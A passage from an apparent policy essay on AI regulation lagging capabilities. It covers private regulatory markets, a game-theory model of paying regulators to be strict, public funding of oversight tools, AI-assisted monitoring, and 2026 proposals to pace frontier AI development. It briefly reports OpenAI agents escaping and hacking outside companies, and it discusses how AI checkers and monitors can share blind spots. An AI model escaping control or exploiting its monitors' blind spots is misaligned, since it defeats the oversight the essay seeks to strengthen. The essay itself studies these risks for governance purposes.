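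Much of that growth came just before January 2019, when Canada began requiring makers of all but the lowest-risk devices to have these audits. The programme therefore supports the claim that a legal duty attracts paying customers and private suppliers. It is weaker evidence that private regulators invent better tests, because the auditors mostly check whether a company's management practices meet existing standards.

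Europe's longer experience with private certifiers of medical devices is less encouraging. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants. In 2010 French inspectors found that the implant maker had been using cheap industrial silicone and hiding it during the certifier's visits. The European Union passed stricter rules in 2017, including unannounced inspections, and made every certifier apply for approval again. Too few certifiers qualified in time to handle the work, and in 2023 legislators postponed the deadlines for many devices to 2027 or 2028. Strict licensing can therefore create a shortage of overseers, at least for a while.

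The closest match to the full design is in England and Wales, where a 2007 law created the Legal Services Board to approve and supervise the bodies that regulate lawyers. By 2019 the Board had approved nine regulators. Clark and Hadfield found little competition between them and little innovation in how they regulated. Each regulator was tied to a professional title, such as solicitor or barrister, so a solicitor could not easily switch to the barristers' regulator without retraining. Clark and Hadfield think better rules on switching would have solved this. They may be right, but the case shows only that several licensed regulators can coexist, not that competition improves them.

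Hadfield compares FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, with a regulatory market. Nearly every American firm that sells securities to the public must join FINRA. These firms therefore cannot choose a more lenient regulator, but FINRA has no competitor to make it improve.

FINRA's record is mixed. Its own review in 2009 found that it had missed opportunities to uncover the financier Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud. It also publishes the disciplinary histories of individual brokers, so outsiders can study how well the system works. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used these records and found that about 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and about a third of those were repeat offenders. A similar public record of failures by the AI systems each IVO had approved would fill the largest gap in SB 813.

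FINRA's experience also raises a legal problem for the American version of the proposal. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a member firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought the Constitution probably forbids a private body from putting a firm out of business without prior government review. The ruling was preliminary, but a private AI regulator that could bar a developer from selling a model would probably face the same challenge. Public officials might then have to review the regulator's most important decisions one by one, and they would need to understand the tests behind those decisions.

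### Paying overseers to be strict

Even an honest private regulator has to decide how much to spend on finding problems. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models that choice mathematically, with two groups of players, private regulators and AI companies, and a government that decides how to pay the regulators.

In the model, a regulator first chooses whether to be strict or lax. Being strict costs it 1 unit and gives it a 60 per cent chance of catching a company that neglects safety, while being lax costs nothing and catches nobody. Companies see the regulator's choice and then race in pairs to develop a new AI system. A company that neglects safety works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60 per cent chance of a disaster that wipes out its gains. If a strict regulator catches it, it has to slow to half the speed of a safe company.

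With the winner's prize set at 100 and the cost of safety at 1, the company payoffs are roughly as follows:

| Company's choice | Regulator | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Lax | 49 | −1 |
| Unsafe | Lax | 60 | 30 |
| Safe | Strict | 49 | 39 |
| Unsafe | Strict | 44 | 19 |

Under a lax regulator, each company does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. Both end up with a payoff of 30, although each would get 49 if both were safe. A strict regulator would solve this problem by making safety the better choice for each company, but somebody has to give the regulator an incentive to be strict.

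The government cannot simply pay every regulator the same amount, because a lax one would take the money and save the cost of being strict. Bova and colleagues compare two other schemes. A *bounty* pays regulators only for catching unsafe companies. A *vigilant incentive* pays every regulator, but the government takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, a regulator's profit is:

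| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, strict | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, strict | Vigilant, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is strict | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because the companies in the last row behave well under a strict regulator, which then catches nobody and earns nothing. Regulators stop being strict, and the companies go back to neglecting safety. Raising the bounty does not help, since a strict regulator would still have nobody to catch. Bova and colleagues add that a bounty would tempt regulators to invent or exaggerate violations.

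The vigilant incentive sustains strict oversight only when companies adapt to the regulator. If companies are always safe, a lax regulator earns more because it gets the same payment without the cost of strict oversight. If they are always unsafe, a strict regulator misses too many of them and loses money. Bova and colleagues simulate players who gradually copy whoever is doing best. Many regulators in the simulations become strict, though some become lax again when companies have behaved well for a while.

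This result depends on the government finding out what the regulators miss. Suppose it discovers only a share q of a lax regulator's failures. When companies adapt, a strict regulator earns g − 1, where g is the payment, and a lax one earns g × (1 − q) on average. Being strict then pays only if

g × q > 1

With a payment of 1.2 times the cost of being strict, the government would have to discover more than 83 per cent of the failures. If it could discover only 10 per cent, it would have to offer more than ten times that cost. The threat of losing a valuable licence could replace some of the payment, which supports Hadfield and Clark's emphasis on revoking licences. For rare catastrophes, the government may discover almost none of the failures in time.

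The model also leaves out the main problem with credit ratings, that clients can shop for a lax rater, because it matches companies with regulators instead of letting them choose. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that companies would probably pay more to regulators they expected to judge them favourably, and leave collusion and capture for later work. With 50 regulators and 50 companies, the model is closer to a market for hiring software than to one for frontier models. It is therefore good evidence about how to pay regulators, but weak evidence that a market in which companies pay their own regulators would produce strict ones.

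Bova and colleagues also compare the market with a government that regulates AI companies directly and catches unsafe ones at the same rate. The government prevents more unsafe behaviour because it never becomes lax. But the market does better overall, because the government also slows companies down when the risk is low enough that society would prefer them to go faster. Private regulators stop investing in those cases because being strict is no longer profitable.

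That advantage comes largely from assuming that the government is always strict. A real agency could relax its rules for low-risk systems, as the European Union does, although it might judge the risks badly. The basic model also includes only the damage that a disaster does to the company responsible. When Bova and colleagues add large enough harm to everyone else, for example a fifth of the benefit of getting new AI sooner, overregulation is no longer an important concern. The case for private regulators over a public one is therefore strongest for uses of AI whose failures mainly hurt the company itself, and weakest for models that could help someone attack a hospital or make a biological weapon.

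## Public funding, AI-assisted oversight and slower AI development

A government that does not want to rely on private regulators could pay outside inventors to build oversight tools, use AI to make the tools cheaper, or make developers slow down. A government can pay for an invention without employing the inventor, which is a reason to doubt Hadfield and Clark's claim that governments cannot replace the missing private capital. AI might also make the research behind the tools less expensive than they claim. A slowdown would not address the causes of the lag, but regulators would not have to move as fast to keep up.

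### Paying for tools with public money

A *grant* pays researchers before they have found anything, so the funder bears the cost of failure. A *prize* pays only those who succeed. In an *advance purchase commitment*, a government promises to buy a product that does not exist yet, at a stated price, if it meets a stated specification. With a prize or a purchase commitment, the inventors bear the cost of failure.

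*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A third of Anthropic's research and development spending in the first half of 2026 would be about $3.2 billion, well above what philanthropists expected to give to AI safety in the whole year. But the company would still choose what to study. It could spend the money on making its own models more reliable, which customers pay for anyway, and not on tools for regulators, such as a test for hiring software.

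Public grants are small by comparison. Britain's research agency ARIA has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme of research into mathematical guarantees that an AI system will stay within set limits. In 2024, the AI Security Institute announced £8.5 million for research on protecting society from AI, and in 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, partly financed by companies and charities. The three British sums total about $111 million over several years, less than Anthropic took in on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. In the United States, the National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million in 2023 in the first round of a programme on safe machine learning.

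Grants suit problems that nobody can specify yet, and much of the science of AI testing is at that stage. But grants mostly produce papers and prototypes, and no regulator has to use the results. A prize is more likely to produce a working tool, but the tool may soon become outdated. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks and in 2025 gave one of its top prizes to Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. Less than a year later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the Cybench challenges it tried, given up to 30 attempts at each.

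The best-known advance purchase commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to raise the price manufacturers would receive for doses sold to poor countries. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that more than 150 million children had received the vaccines. However, two manufacturers already had vaccines in late-stage development when the scheme began, so it mainly encouraged them to produce more and is weaker evidence that a promise to buy can bring about an invention.

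The vaccine scheme also specified exactly which vaccines were eligible: they had to cover the strains behind at least 60 per cent of serious infections in the target region, including three named strains. Officials could write a similar specification for a few AI tools. They might promise to buy a tool that finds at least 90 per cent of the dangerous abilities that a public laboratory has hidden in secret test models and raises a false alarm on no more than 5 per cent of harmless models. But nobody can write a specification for "fair" hiring software until an authority has chosen a measure of fairness, however much money the government offers.

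A promise to buy a risky invention also has to be large, because an inventor will take part only if

reward × chance of success > cost of trying

A purchase commitment must offer more than £50 million to attract an inventor whose £5 million project has a one-in-ten chance of working. The government would pay nothing if every inventor failed. If it instead spent £50 million on grants for ten such projects, it would probably get at least one success, but it would lose all the money if all ten failed. A purchase commitment therefore protects taxpayers better than grants when officials know exactly what they want. Because a new generation of models could defeat the tool, the government should pay in yearly instalments, each conditional on the tool passing a new set of secret tests.

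### Using AI to check AI

Hadfield and Clark imagine a private regulator that builds machine-learning tools and requires the banks it oversees to let it automatically sample their transactions and the performance of their AI systems. A public regulator with the legal power to demand the same access could use the same tools. If AI did much of the work of oversight, better AI would also improve regulation, and regulation would lag less far behind AI capabilities.

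AI could help draft tests. In the earlier example of distressed users, one model could write the million conversations, a second could grade the chatbot's replies, and people could check a sample of the grades. Deciding which features of a conversation matter is harder, and METR's 2026 trial suggests that models cannot yet design useful evaluations by themselves.

AI can also read compliance records. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tested this on 120 extracts, written by a language model, from the technical documents of fictional AI systems. Lawyers judged whether each system broke particular articles of the EU's AI Act, and the best model's ratings agreed fairly closely with theirs. This suggests a small agency could use AI to screen thousands of files and send the doubtful ones to its lawyers. But a model that reads only the documents cannot tell whether a company has described its system truthfully.

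In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier propose tying regulation to this progress. A legislature could pass a rule that takes effect only once AI has cut the cost of complying below a set level, so faster AI progress would bring the rule into force sooner. This would address companies' objections to the cost of paperwork. But it would not have prevented the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties, which legislators blamed on unfinished standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

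Monitoring a system in use is harder than reading files because violations are usually rare. Suppose people have a million conversations a day with a chatbot, and 100 of those conversations break a rule. An AI monitor that catches 99 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent conversations would find 99 violations and raise about 10,000 false alarms. If a person needs five minutes to review each flagged conversation, the agency needs about 105 full-time reviewers. Progress in AI capabilities can make this work much easier, since a monitor that wrongly flags only 0.01 per cent of innocent conversations would reduce the number of reviewers needed to two or three.

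There is already some evidence of AI doing protective work on a large scale. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems in 2026, and its models did much of the finding. The count does not show how serious the issues were. Anthropic also had full access to its systems and could fix problems without asking anyone, but regulators usually have neither advantage.

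### What AI would not speed up

AI can shorten the technical part of making a rule much more easily than the legal part. If technical work takes W months, legal procedure takes L months and AI makes the technical work s times as fast, then

total time = L + W/s

Suppose that the technical work and the legal procedure each take 12 months. If AI does the technical work ten times as fast, the total falls from 24 months to 13.2. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, it would then grow about 13-fold while the regulator prepared the rule, instead of a hundredfold. Even if the technical work took no time, task length would still grow tenfold during the legal procedure.

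*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. Some of this slowness is useful. A model can summarise thousands of public comments overnight, but people need time to find out what the government proposes and to organise against it. A legislature that skipped this stage to reduce its technical deficit would give the public even less say in its decisions.

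Building trust in the AI that does the checking is also hard to speed up. Two AI checkers that each miss 10 per cent of violations would together miss only 1 per cent if their mistakes were independent, but they could still miss 10 per cent if they learned from similar data and miss the same ones. The problem is worse when the regulator buys its checker from a developer it regulates, because the developer may know which mistakes the checker makes. The regulator could use a rival's model or regularly test the checker by planting violations, but it would need skilled staff for both.

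Regulators also need to adopt AI themselves. *The AI Adoption Gap*, by the research organisation Forethought, argues that the US federal government is falling behind private companies in using AI. It warns that the government could be unable to respond to serious AI dangers, or could rush to adopt AI in a crisis without proper safeguards. It recommends hiring technical staff, simplifying procurement, modernising government data, and testing AI before agencies use it for anything important. It also suggests preparing emergency teams of experts who could join the government at short notice.

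This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption less reassuring for regulators. Slow adoption gives a regulator extra time only if the companies it oversees are slow too. If a bank starts using AI agents this year and its supervisor takes three more years to buy the tools to monitor them, the supervisor will lack those tools for the agents' first three years in use.

Governments can adopt AI quickly when they want to. Enow's *The 30-Day problem* describes a Pentagon directive of January 2026 that requires the latest AI models to be in use within 30 days of public release, although ordinary procurement can take years. The directive ordered the military to use AI but did not require anyone to build tools for overseeing it. Thirty days would be enough to run existing tests on a new model, but far too little to build a test like Britain's hardest cyber range.

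### From an open letter to a waiting period

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped and hacked outside companies, AI workers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, all from companies that build frontier models. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next day. The signatories included Amodei and Jack Clark.

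The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development, according to the text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that the world lacks such tools today, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not call for a pause. Clark, one of the signatories, had first argued with Hadfield seven years earlier that governments could not create oversight tools by themselves.

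Some legislators had also concluded that laws were not enough. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI said that coordinated pacing by the companies was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He argued that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. This is a good argument about alignment research but a poor one about regulation, because governments could have used the extra time to set up registers, recruit inspectors and write standards.

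Other leading developers endorsed a slower pace within hours, and on 29 September they signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that there were still no new laws by early December.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally.
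2. Government agencies, or private bodies that they license, test frontier models.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access that employees have.
4. Companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it.
5. The government can block models that reach set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

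The second principle brings back the licensing that Anthropic's leaked bill had left out. As Parekh points out, the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train, since the government could stop training even without an imminent danger. OpenAI's leaders published their own call for shared limits on the same day, but proposed no waiting period or government enforcement.

*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic set itself a wait of only 14 days. The company also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and moved staff to security and monitoring. The difference between 14 days and 60 fits the earlier argument about competition.

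### How much time a wait would buy

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait for new models would delay superintelligence by about 126 days, and a 14-day wait by about 37. The delay is modest because researchers can keep using the best model that has already finished its wait. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model two months behind the newest one has a time horizon about two thirds as long, so it is still a very capable assistant.

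Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay has an effect of two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. His estimates and Gould and Bostock's both come from models built by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so his do not independently confirm theirs. He also warns that his estimates are highly uncertain. Even so, the delays he estimates are far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

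In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström wants AI development to stop, but Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because it would delay AI's benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

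### Regulatory capture and foreign rivals

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks argues that large developers can absorb fixed costs that businesses with many small custom models cannot. If risk assessments, audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue would pay half.

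Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which exempts nearly all the small models Sacks mentions. The objection is stronger for a start-up catching up to the frontier, because it would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. Raising the threshold would help the start-up but exempt more dangerous models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

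Some on the left also worry about industry influence. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, rejects Trump's view that no regulation is needed but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the solution. To address this concern, a legislature could accept the idea of a waiting period but have its own experts set the length and scope.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval system. Amodei wants both and says that obeying AI laws should not protect a company from being sued, according to text quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Liability alone is a poor answer to the largest risks, because a catastrophe could bankrupt the developer.

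The fear of foreign rivals limits how long a country can slow down alone. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, so a 126-day delay could use up one to two thirds of it. He would protect the lead with tighter export controls on chips. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead, so he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. If he is right about how long it would take, a domestic waiting period cannot be enough, but it could still give governments practice at enforcing one.

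### The tools that a slowdown needs

Experts supported the idea of pausing AI development before anyone had good ways to decide when to pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that leading developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The proposal identified only one introductory paper on evaluating such capabilities. There are many more tests now, but Lifland still expects officials to have to make contested judgements about which models to block, because the science of risk assessment is weak.

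Amodei's waiting period applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities". If the law set the threshold at a 50 per cent longer time horizon than the last model, a company could make four successive improvements of 40 per cent each and nearly quadruple the horizon without ever having to wait. An agency could close this loophole by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a wait. It would still need a capability measure precise enough to detect a 50 per cent difference, and METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was far too wide for that.

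An inspector must also find out what the company does with a new model while it waits. Anthropic allows its staff to use the model for safety and security work during the 14 days, but not for research that would make future models more capable. The two are hard to separate, since a faster way to run experiments helps both. Evaluators inside the company could question the staff and read the records of what its agents did. With thousands of agents at work, the evaluators would have to trust an AI to search those records.

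Other countries may not admit inspectors to their companies. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, so that inspectors could compare these copies with the owner's account of its training runs. If a secret run used 1 per cent of a country's chips, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was used in the run. But they would have to know where all the chips were. The method would be better for enforcing a ban on large training runs than a waiting period, because it would not show inspectors whether a company was using a finished model to plan its next one.

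These verification tools would make a slowdown enforceable, but the gap would shrink only if people also used the extra time to build tests. A wait of 60 to 90 days is long enough to run METR's existing evaluation but not to build a harder one, which took METR almost ten months. The table shows how much longer the tasks that AI can do become in the time it takes to build a new test.

| Time to build the test | Task length doubles every 3.6 months | Task length doubles every 7.2 months |
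|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 6.9 times | 2.6 times |
| 5 months | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |

Halving the speed of AI progress helps as much as halving the time it takes to build a test, and a government could try to do both. Companies could let outside testers use each new model as soon as training ends, while their own capability researchers wait. Public grants could pay for the testers' work and computing power. If testers had to wait for the new models along with everyone else, and building a test took them 20 months, task length would again grow 6.9-fold in that time and the slowdown would not have helped them.
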